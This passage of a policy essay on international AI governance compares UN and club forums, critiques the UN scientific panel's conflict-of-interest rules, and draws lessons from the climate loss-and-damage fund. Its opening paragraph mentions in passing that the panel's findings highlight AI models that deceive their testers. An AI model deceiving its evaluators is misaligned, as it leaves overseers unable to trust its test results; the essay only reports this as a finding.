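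Tucker and colleagues argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems in less depth, and so mirrors the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The page counts only partly support this. Rights, democracy and unequal access together fill far more pages than cyberattacks, agents and loss of control. But the findings open with AI's growing abilities and with models that deceive their testers, and a busy minister may not read much further. Tucker and colleagues are also right that the Panel never explains how it chose or ranked its subjects.

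The UN's published rules address some of the criticism. Members must disclose potential financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and the UN says the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The drafting staff answer to the Panel on content. The members also had little time, since they first met in March and finished a preliminary report within about three months. But the rules don't let outsiders see a member's interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

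Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee that can make members withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict. They also want governments to pay into a common pool, and the Panel's scientific work to be separate from its secretariat, which the UN's digital technologies office coordinates. According to Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, governments had not wanted that office to provide the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies.

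Independence from governments is more contentious. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some say in guiding the Panel's administration. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions and approve the summary line by line, which gives small states a formal say but also lets powerful ones weaken sentences they dislike. A more independent AI panel is better protected from pressure by the United States or China, but countries such as Malawi also have less chance to persuade it.

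Publishing disagreements would be easier and would help settle whether the wider membership matters. Nobody can tell from the July report whether the three members who work in Africa wanted language failures to come before loss of control. In February, Britain asked the members to publish how they would handle differences of opinion, and they could still do so before their first comprehensive report in 2027.

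## Whether the agenda should be set at the United Nations or in smaller groups

Malawi can send a minister to the UN's Global Dialogue, but it has no seat at the G7 or the OECD. If governments settle the risk agenda at the UN, the minister can at least argue for including language failures. If they settle it in a forum that chooses its own members, Malawi will learn the outcome only after the decision is made. However, a smaller forum might agree on something useful while the UN's 193 member governments are still debating.

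### Who should have a say

The main moral argument for a universal forum is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados appealed to it at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, complaining that small states often lack "the opportunity to share perspective in the rules that affect them", according to allAfrica. Guterres argued at the same summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

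The principle is circular, as is well known, because nobody can tell who is affected until somebody has chosen the subject. A meeting on how companies test frontier models seems to concern only a few developers and their governments, but it plainly concerns Nigeria if the question is whether those tests should cover Hausa. Whoever chooses the subject therefore also chooses who seems to have a claim to attend. The natural solution is to invite everyone who could be affected by any likely subject, which for AI means nearly every country. The principle is therefore a better argument for setting the agenda in a universal forum than for drafting every technical standard there.

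It also leaves open how much say each country should get, which could mean a speech, a vote or a veto. Even a government with a vote may not speak for the citizens its own welfare software has harmed. Mottley wanted something more direct than a vote. She agreed that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". French advisers had used the term "kill switch" in June for Washington's power over foreign customers, and Mottley wanted the customer to have one too.

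The practical argument for the UN is that only it can put all the disputed subjects before all the governments concerned. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper that Norway funded, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) predict that rules made in smaller groups would reflect the power of the few states and companies that already control AI. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards.

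### Why smaller groups agree faster

Larger groups can be much less likely to agree on a text. Suppose every member has to agree, and each government independently has a 2 percent chance of finding the text unacceptable. The chance of agreement is then 0.98 raised to the power of the number of members, which is 87 percent for the G7's seven countries, 46 percent for the OECD's 38 and 2 percent for the UN's 193.

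Large groups reach consensus more often than they would if each government objected independently, because governments often object together and a chair can delete the sentences that cause trouble. Those deletions also help explain why the resulting texts are vague. The decision rule matters as much as the size of the group. If the 193 UN member states needed only a majority, a text with wide support would almost certainly pass. The General Assembly can vote by majority, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are not binding, so states that lose the vote can carry on as before.

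People who favour clubs also argue that the countries that build frontier AI have to be present. American and Chinese institutions produce most of the notable models, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal the two have made on AI incidents.

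China is not in the G7, the OECD or Pax Silica, and the United States is not in China's WAICO. Someone who thinks both frontier AI powers must be present should therefore prefer either a deal between the two or a forum open to both, such as the UN.

### What clubs lose by leaving countries out

In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan looked at the question from the point of view of a rich country's officials. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the post shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan accepted that small groups are quicker and that a few countries produce most of the risk. Also in their favour, she added, small groups can make rules that spread. The OECD's plan for a global minimum tax, for example, began among rich countries and the G20 and grew to more than 130 participants.

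She argues for inclusion first because, as AI becomes cheaper to build, more countries will be able to make dangerous systems, and one government's failure could defeat an agreement. She worries most about software for designing biological agents because it needs relatively little compute. If one country lets somebody publish a tool that helps people make biological weapons, people everywhere can use it. A small group of countries that wants to prevent this will eventually need the cooperation of governments it left out.

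Those governments may by then be less willing to cooperate. Adan argues that early members are more likely to stay committed, and that a first agreement can lock in a framing of the problem that later members find hard to accept. For example, an agreement that starts from the danger of AI spreading may look like a threat to countries that want more of it. Three years later, Pakistan's foreign minister raised a similar concern, warning against "gatekeeping".

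She cites two treaties as evidence, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and suggests that they failed because rich countries had shut others out. These examples are weaker than they look because opponents inside the rich countries defeated both agreements, though exclusion may also have damaged them. The investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France, an OECD member, withdrew from the talks, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in Europe.

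The tax example, which she offers as an argument for clubs, supports Adan better than she suggests. The OECD's rules did spread, but many of the countries they reached wanted a different forum. African governments were unhappy with how the OECD had run the negotiations and pressed to move tax cooperation to the UN, and in 2023 the General Assembly voted to start work on a convention.

Adan also warned that excluded countries might join a rival coalition led by China. WAICO now has 29 founding signatories, so the prediction has held up fairly well, though China had its own reasons to set up an organisation. She argues too that developing countries know about AI problems that rich ones rarely face, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

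### Forum shopping

Governments can switch between forums, taking an issue to whichever body seems most likely to produce the result they want. This is called forum shopping. A country might prefer a smaller group if it has few allies at the UN, or the UN if smaller groups exclude it.

The United States has changed its preferred forum more visibly than most countries. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) notes that it endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. By September 2025 it was saying that the UN was not the right venue and that it preferred to work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the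 Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Forum shopping explains only part of this, because the United States seems to object to much of the content as well as to the venue. A government that objected only to the UN would presumably accept similar promises elsewhere, but the United States also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. It was also not among the first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

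China supports a central role for the UN while building its own organisation. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, it courted developing countries with training, infrastructure and a promise of more influence, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). A former president of Mongolia, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told the conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". A government that shares this view may find the Shanghai conference more welcoming than a summit on frontier safety.

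Smaller countries can use several forums too. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica in late June 2026. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue, and Costa Rica's science minister co-chaired its session on safety. The two countries may have wanted reliable access to chips from Pax Silica and a voice in the Global Dialogue. But every extra forum takes up officials' time, and only a few governments can found a new one when the existing ones don't suit them. Forum shopping therefore tends to favour the United States, China and France over countries like Malawi.

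### The forums in 2026

France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Its signatories promised to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Six countries and ten companies signed at first. Two weeks later, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He wanted to make agreement to its voluntary principles a condition for access to markets.

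The table compares the Paris Call with five other forums. Most of the details about the G7, Pax Silica and WAICO come from Tanner and colleagues.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Risks it stresses | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 at Évian, June | Seven rich countries and the EU, with five guests | Consensus | Harm to children, insecure supply chains, AI incidents | Nine declarations, one of them on protecting minors online |
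| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Consensus | Poor risk management by AI developers | AI principles and a voluntary reporting scheme for developers |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Members sign a non-binding declaration | Insecure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | Ten new partners in June and a customs pilot in Panama |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | Members sign a founding agreement | Unequal access to AI | The founding agreement, with a planned seat in Shanghai |
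| Paris Call, November | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders | Each signs voluntarily | Unsafe frontier AI, serious incidents | Promises on testing and alerts |
| Global Dialogue, July | Open to all 193 UN members | Takes no binding decisions | Divides between countries, human rights abuses, harm to children | A summary by the co-chairs |

The forums' main concerns largely match their members' interests. Countries that make chips or supply minerals worry about supply chains, and countries with little AI worry about access to it. Child protection is the exception, since both the G7 and the Global Dialogue featured it prominently. It may be the easiest issue to agree on because hardly any government wants to oppose protecting children.

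Some small groups also give companies more access than most governments get. At the Évian summit, G7 leaders had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as guests, but countries that were neither members nor guests, such as Bangladesh, had less access to the leaders than these companies did.

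A smaller group does not guarantee follow-through either. The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to the voluntary reporting scheme for developers. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts a month later.

### What the figure of 118 countries means

Supporters of a UN forum often say that 118 countries are outside every major AI governance initiative. Camelli and de Mooij cite this figure, as do UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (2025) and UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. All three took it from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report by the Secretary-General's advisory body.

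The advisers checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven initiatives outside the UN, including texts from the OECD, the G20 and the G7 and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Seven states, all developed countries, had joined every initiative, 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none.

The figure measures formal participation in a chosen list of texts. It is good evidence that most countries had no part in those texts, but it does not show that 118 countries had no AI policy or had never discussed AI with other governments. A state could have been active on AI at UNESCO, for example, and still be among the 118, because the list left out the UN's own work. The choice of list also partly explains the other number. Only G7 members could join the G7's text, so no more than seven countries could have joined every text.

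Calling all 118 countries "excluded" is also too strong. A country can join the G7 only by invitation, but governments outside the OECD can adopt its AI principles, and some have.

Camelli and de Mooij wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded", but that count is now out of date. The following month, 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 11 of the 86 had joined none of them.

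### What the Global Dialogue may do

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* says the Dialogue is meant to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to make open discussion of AI governance easier. The discussion should help AI contribute to development and close digital divides within and between countries. The stated purpose is therefore mainly about development.

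The Dialogue meets for two days a year, alternating between New York and Geneva, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins*. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff.

Developing countries had wanted more than the resolution gave them. When the Assembly adopted it, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, notably robust capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The bloc got a forum that every state can attend, and in return accepted that the forum cannot require anyone to pay for anything.

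The Dialogue may not last. The United Nations describes it as a yearly event and has set the second session for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. But participants in the July policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that its current mandate covers only one more session, while members of the UN Panel serve for three years. The New York session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue, so that would be an obvious time for governments to decide whether to extend the Dialogue.

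The new co-chairs come from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, and South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. None of the smaller groups in the table would have chosen those two countries to lead together.

### Who came to Geneva and what they agreed

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' count of more than 3,000 participants in Geneva, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. All 193 member states were invited and, by the co-chairs' count, about 84 percent came, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table.

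Many of those delegations were new to this kind of meeting. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven initiatives the advisory body counted, so at least 88 of the 163 must have come from the 118 that had joined none. Guterres went further in Bridgetown, saying that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, because the General Assembly had been discussing AI resolutions since 2024 and all its members could take part. He may have meant discussions of the kind the advisory body counted.

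The co-chairs found "emerging convergence" on AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation, and probably no government would reject any of the four. In their summary, they call for sustained investment to close the divides but do not give an amount or say who should pay. On cooperation, they say the UN offers a distinctive place to bring everyone together, which is largely an argument for holding the meeting. None of the four areas limits what a company may build or a state may use.

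According to the Global Network Initiative's read-out, five civil society coalitions had asked the co-chairs for more specific language. They wanted a list of uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases the threat of biological weapons. They also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice in Geneva and that there were few chances to talk directly with governments.

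Costa Rica made the most practical proposal. According to the UN transcript, its representative wanted countries to agree before the 2027 session on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test AI in many languages. Countries would later accept one another's tests and audits. A small group of experts could draft most of this, and the Dialogue could then discuss the result. This would keep the speed of a small group while letting all countries help choose the subjects, as long as the drafters included people from countries that need the language tests.

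### The call for a framework within a year

In Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice.

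He repeated the proposal at the Security Council the next day and argued that AI companies should answer for their products, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Poorer countries need support to use the framework. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give each country a basic level of computing power.

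It is less clear what kind of agreement Guterres has in mind. Gill said that the framework is "not a treaty, it's not regulation" and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A voluntary guide like this might be possible within a year. But an American or Chinese company could turn away an independent evaluator unless its own government, or a large market such as the EU, required it to cooperate. The oversight Guterres wants therefore needs more than a voluntary guide.

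The timetable is also difficult. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments. The Dialogue meets in May but does not negotiate, so the General Assembly would have to arrange the drafting elsewhere. That same month, a UN committee had split badly over a much less ambitious text on civilian AI.

A voluntary appeal has gathered support faster. Twenty countries backed the Finnish and Norwegian call to control frontier AI at its launch in September, and two months later the total was 32. Gill presented the call as momentum for the UN's proposal, and participants in Bridgetown urged others to support it. A small group can thus help a universal process, though Finland and Norway cannot commit countries that have not signed.

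### Whether membership changed the agenda

The Dialogue changed both who took part and what they discussed. Britain had called the Bletchley summit to discuss frontier AI, while Chatham House describes the Geneva meeting as a discussion of the risks from a widening technological gap between countries.

It is harder to show that universal membership caused the difference. The New Delhi summit had already moved towards access and development five months earlier, and India decided whom to invite. Interest in AI was also rising more widely. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Some delegations in Geneva would probably have wanted to discuss AI wherever governments met.

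A better test is whether an international body will now study a danger, fund work on it and make rules about it. There has been some progress on study. In November the UN Panel published a brief on capacity-building that stresses the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, and it has also published one on the risks from AI agents. There has been very little progress on funding, because the Global Fund still has a target rather than a budget. There has been no progress on rules, either for poor countries' complaints or for catastrophic risks.

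The smaller groups have not been much better than the UN at making rules, since most of their commitments are voluntary too. But some of their members have money and equipment to back their priorities. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million to build a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals among Pax Silica's members, starting with Panama's ports. No forum has offered anything similar for testing medical translation in Tigrinya, although Ethiopia can now raise the subject at the UN's annual Dialogue for as long as it continues.

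## What the climate regime shows about adding neglected harms later

Small island states have been in a similar position at the UN climate talks since 1991. They could repeatedly raise the harm they feared most, the loss of their land to the sea. Governments did not agree to set up a fund for such losses until 2022, and at the end of November 2026 disaster-hit countries were still waiting for its help, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). This history looks like a warning to anyone who plans to deal with catastrophic AI risks now and add poorer countries' complaints later, though AI differs from carbon dioxide in ways that limit the comparison.

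### Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage

Mitigation means cutting or absorbing greenhouse gas emissions so that the planet warms less. Adaptation means preparing for the warming that comes anyway. Loss and damage is the harm people suffer despite both, and responding to it is sometimes called the "third pillar" of climate action (International Bar Association, *The ‘third pillar’ of climate action*).

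The flood that struck Nepal and China in August 2026 involved mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage. It followed the collapse of a mountainside and killed more than 1,400 people. Researchers at World Weather Attribution found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that helped hold the rock in place. Earlier cuts in emissions would have been mitigation, and better warning systems downstream would have been adaptation. Nepal now has to rebuild homes, schools and hydropower dams, which is a response to loss and damage.

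Rich countries with high emissions had good reasons to prefer mitigation. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so when Britain pays for a solar farm in India, it protects itself too. The solar farm can also repay a loan by selling electricity, whereas a sea wall in Tuvalu protects only Tuvalu and earns nothing. Funding for loss and damage was even less attractive, because paying for harm already done can look like admitting unlimited liability.

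Tuvalu emits so little that it cannot protect itself by cutting emissions. It depends on other countries' cuts, so it wanted help in case those cuts came too late.

### From an insurance pool to a fund

In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, a coalition formed the year before, proposed an international insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for damage from rising seas. Industrialised countries would have to pay into it. Half of each country's contribution would depend on its share of their combined national income and half on its share of their combined carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 30 percent of the income and 40 percent of the emissions would pay 35 percent of the cost.

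Industrialised countries did not accept this. The 1992 climate convention kept a passing mention of insurance, but Climate Funds Update (2026), a research project on climate finance, points out that it did not explicitly include loss and damage. The islands had a coalition and a detailed plan but little to bargain with. Most of the damage they described was still a forecast, so they had the same trouble as people who now put catastrophic AI risk first in getting governments to pay for something that had not happened.

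The phrase "loss and damage" first appeared in a negotiated text in Bali in 2007, the same year the UN's climate scientists called global warming "unequivocal". Three years later, governments agreed to study the subject.

In November 2013 Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in the Philippines, a few days before the Warsaw climate talks opened. The Philippine negotiator fasted during the talks, and developing countries walked out of a late-night session on loss and damage. The talks set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, which collects knowledge, coordinates organisations and is supposed to encourage more support, but it had no money to distribute.

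The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave loss and damage its own article, Article 8, separate from adaptation. This was mainly the result of a bargain. Vulnerable states got the article, and the United States, worried about compensation claims, got a sentence in the accompanying decision saying that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Developed countries also kept loss and damage out of their obligations to provide climate finance.

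The sentence did not settle liability for good. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe reparations if the injured state can show a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the harm. Vanuatu had led the campaign for that opinion.

Governments next created the Santiago Network, which arranges technical advice. Climate Funds Update reports that the network first provided assistance in 2025, to Vanuatu, 34 years after the insurance proposal. At the Glasgow talks in 2021, developing countries asked for a body to provide money but got a "dialogue" about funding.

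They won the fund a year later in Egypt. Floods in Pakistan had affected 33 million people that summer, and Pakistan was chairing the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77. Scientists had found that climate change had probably made the rain heavier. The bloc stayed united, and near the end of the talks the European Union dropped its opposition in return for focusing on the most vulnerable countries and seeking more donors.

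Disasters came shortly before both the Warsaw and the Egyptian agreements, so they probably helped. But poor countries had suffered severe storms and floods for decades without getting either agreement. Pakistan's floods seem to have mattered so much because a large coalition already had a specific demand, and because scientists could say something about the cause within weeks.

### What the fund can pay

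According to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, the fund covers economic losses and non-economic ones, including losses of lives, culture and biodiversity. These losses can come from sudden disasters or from slow changes such as rising seas.

Rich countries had wanted a narrower fund that would fill a limited number of gaps and help particularly vulnerable countries. They also wanted the World Bank to host it, arguing that this would be faster and attract more money. Developing countries feared that the Bank would weaken the fund's accountability to the climate talks, but accepted the Bank as host for at least four years. The 2023 Dubai agreement made all contributions voluntary.

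| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged by October 2026 | Over $820 million |
| Available in July 2026 | $474 million |
| Signed for but not yet received, July 2026 | $128 million |
| Pledged without a signed agreement, July 2026 | $197 million |
| Requested by developing countries | About $2.8 billion |
| Estimated losses in developing countries by 2030 | $447–894 billion a year |

The total for pledges and the requests come from Arasu (2026), in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, the July figures from Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, and the estimate of losses from Climate Funds Update. The requests come from 119 countries, according to Lucks, Banerjee and Aleksandrova (2026), in *Will Nepal’s flood be a wake-up call for global climate solidarity?*

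The estimate of losses is very uncertain, as its range suggests, and nobody expects one fund to cover them all. But pledges fall far short even of a lower estimate. Developing countries' board members put economic damage at about $395 billion in 2025, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* (2025). That is more than $1 billion a day, so everything governments have ever pledged would cover about 18 hours of damage.

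Nepal's ministers asked for help five days after the flood. In October, about eight weeks after the flood, the fund's board provisionally set aside $20 million for a recovery that the government expects to cost $4.7 billion. The grant still needed final approval, according to CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026). Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance* and the text from the November climate talks both give the grant as $21.6 million. The difference matches the 8 percent that the board has set aside for oversight on other grants. Either amount is less than half of one percent of the expected cost. All the money pledged to the fund would cover about 17 percent of it.

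Campaigners blame part of the delay on the World Bank. In *Starved for Resources* (2026), ActionAid USA complained in July that the fund had not paid "a single cent" to affected communities, although the Bank's supporters had promised speed. But the fund would have had too little money to distribute even with a faster host.

More seats for developing countries did not solve this problem. They hold 14 of the board's 26 seats, but that majority cannot make donors pay. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that rich countries' members got the pilot phase cut from about $300 million to $250 million. The board added $92 million in July 2026. At the same meeting, developed countries wanted a decision "encouraging" new contributions rather than "urging" them, though the board eventually adopted "urging". Developed countries also rejected a pledging event that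 year.

The argument continued at the climate talks in Antalya in November. China wanted a deadline for rules on rapid payments, so that the next disaster would not require another emergency board meeting. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the EU called such detail "micro-managing" and the rules disappeared from the text. Hong, Palmuu and ActionAid USA all favour larger payments from rich countries, but figures from the World Bank, which holds the fund's money, support their complaint about the fund's size.

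### Why being listed early was not enough

The islands might not have done much better if governments had accepted loss and damage in 1992. Adaptation is a useful comparison because it was in the convention from the start. Article 4 commits developed countries to help particularly vulnerable developing countries meet the costs of adapting.

Adaptation has received far more money than loss and damage but much less than mitigation. By the OECD's count, developed countries provided or mobilised $115.9 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2022. About 60 percent went to mitigation, 28 percent to adaptation, and the rest to both. The total rose to $136.7 billion in 2024, according to *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026). The UN Environment Programme found that developing countries received $26 billion in public money for adaptation in 2023 and will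 need at least $310 billion a year for it by 2035.

New pledges suggest that funding will not improve quickly. In Antalya the Adaptation Fund, an older and smaller UN fund, raised $50.2 million, more than half of it from Spain. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Governments have agreed to mobilise $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035 but set no separate target for adaptation or for loss and damage.

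An early place on the agenda probably helped adaptation, but donors still spent most on action that also protects them. The same incentive exists in AI. Britain has a reason to pay for tests of whether a frontier model can help someone build a biological weapon, because they protect people in Britain. It has less reason to pay for tests of medical translation in Tigrinya, which mostly protect people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, however early the subject appears in a declaration.

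### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 convention also contains the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All countries share a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they caused more of the problem through their past emissions and have more money and technology to address it.

The principle has been hard to apply as countries change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding emissions targets only to developed countries. The United States never ratified it, partly because China and India had no targets. Within about a decade, China was the world's largest emitter. In Paris, governments kept the principle but let each country set its own target.

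In its May 2026 submission to the Global Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to recognise the principle as a "ground norm for international AI governance". It cited international solidarity and the need to redress the lasting effects of "extractivism in the digital economy", which it said fall disproportionately on the South. It also proposed public international finance for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres coordinated from a central hub and named after the European physics laboratory. The Forum did not say which countries would owe money or how much.

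Such a rule might resemble the formula from 1991. Suppose governments split the Global Fund on AI's $3 billion target, dividing half according to each country's share of the world economy and half according to its share of known AI computing power. The United States has roughly 26 percent of the world economy and 75 percent of the computing power, so it would pay about half the total, or $1.5 billion. China, with about 17 and 15 percent, would pay around $480 million.

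Charging countries for the computing power they host would avoid Kyoto's fixed list of rich countries, and China would pay although it is a developing country. But computing power is a poor measure of harm. A data centre that forecasts floods would count as much as one of the same size that produces deepfakes, and Malaysia would be charged for a centre that mainly serves an American company. The United States would also almost certainly refuse to pay.

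### Where AI differs from carbon dioxide

Governments can estimate each country's emissions in tonnes and add them up over a century, but AI harm has no such unit. Nobody can add a wrongly cancelled welfare payment to a job that never came to Nairobi and calculate America's share of the total. In April, Danish was still asking the UN Panel to find out who bears the burdens of AI, so a claim for compensation on behalf of whole countries would have little evidence to support it.

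Single AI failures, however, can be easier to trace than climate damage. The greenhouse gases that warmed Nepal's mountains came from billions of engines, farms and power stations. When Google Translate turns "antibiotics" into "insecticide", the tool's maker is known, and a researcher can enter the sentence again to check. The comparison with climate is therefore weakest for job losses and lost income. A patient may also be able to prove more about a faulty medical tool than the comparison suggests, though she would still need a court able to hear her case.

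AI also changes much faster than climate diplomacy moves. Governments agreed on the loss and damage fund in November 2022, ten days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the fund's board made its first provisional grant, AI had advanced from ChatGPT to Mythos. A 30-year negotiation over an AI system would end long after people had stopped using it. But some effects could outlast the system, such as the loss of an export industry or the lack of support for a language.

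Cutting emissions in rich countries directly protects Tuvalu, whereas slowing AI could protect Kenya's call centres while delaying a better medical tool for its clinics. The contrast is not absolute, since poor countries also need energy and resisted early limits on their own emissions because they feared for their growth. But they have never asked for a larger share of the pollution, and many of them want more AI.

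Exemptions can also matter more for AI than for climate. Warming depends on total emissions, so excusing Nepal from cuts barely affects it. With some AI dangers, such as the biological design software that worries Adan, exempting one country may be enough to defeat a rule. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities is therefore better for deciding who pays for AI safety than who has to follow the most important safety rules.

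Governments have combined common rules with unequal payments before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, developing countries had to give up the same main chemicals as rich ones but got about ten more years to do it. A fund supported by rich countries pays their agreed extra costs. An AI agreement could similarly require every country to control dangerous biological tools and have richer states pay for the staff and equipment, though a ten-year grace period would make little sense for such tools.

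### Lessons that still apply

The most useful lesson concerns money. The islands' 1991 plan specified who would pay and how to calculate each share. The 2022 fund had a board, a host and a mandate before it had a dependable source of income, and it still has to ask for donations. Voluntary pledges can also shrink. Palmuu reports that Britain halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, in 2026. The Global Fund on AI is also meant to rely on voluntary contributions, so it could easily end up in the same position.

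A compulsory formula might have kept rich countries out of the loss and damage fund, and a small fund is better than none. A levy is a possible compromise. The Adaptation Fund once received 2 percent of the credits from a UN carbon-trading scheme, which brought in roughly $200 million without yearly appeals to donors. That income fell sharply when credit prices collapsed. A small charge on cloud computing might be steadier, since demand for AI is growing, but the cloud companies' home countries would have to agree to it.

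Developing countries could also make better use of donors' self-interest. Adaptation and loss and damage funding mostly helps the recipient, so donors have been less willing to pay for it. But testing AI in neglected languages also helps close gaps in the safeguards that protect Britain, so it may be easier to fund as part of frontier safety than as a separate programme. Support for displaced workers doesn't protect donors in this way and would need its own funding.

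Agreeing on the conditions for payment before an emergency also helps. Nepal had to wait for a special board meeting because the fund had no rule for rapid payments. If governments want to help a hospital that suddenly loses a foreign AI service, they could decide now what counts as a cut-off, who confirms it and how quickly a backup has to be running.

Finally, the long campaign for the fund gained strength as the evidence improved. Climate researchers could compare today's floods with weather records from before most of the warming. Records of AI failures are much thinner, and companies often replace the systems that caused them within a year or two. Hospitals in Ethiopia could start saving mistranslated instructions now, with the date and the tool's version, before governments decide whether anyone owes compensation.
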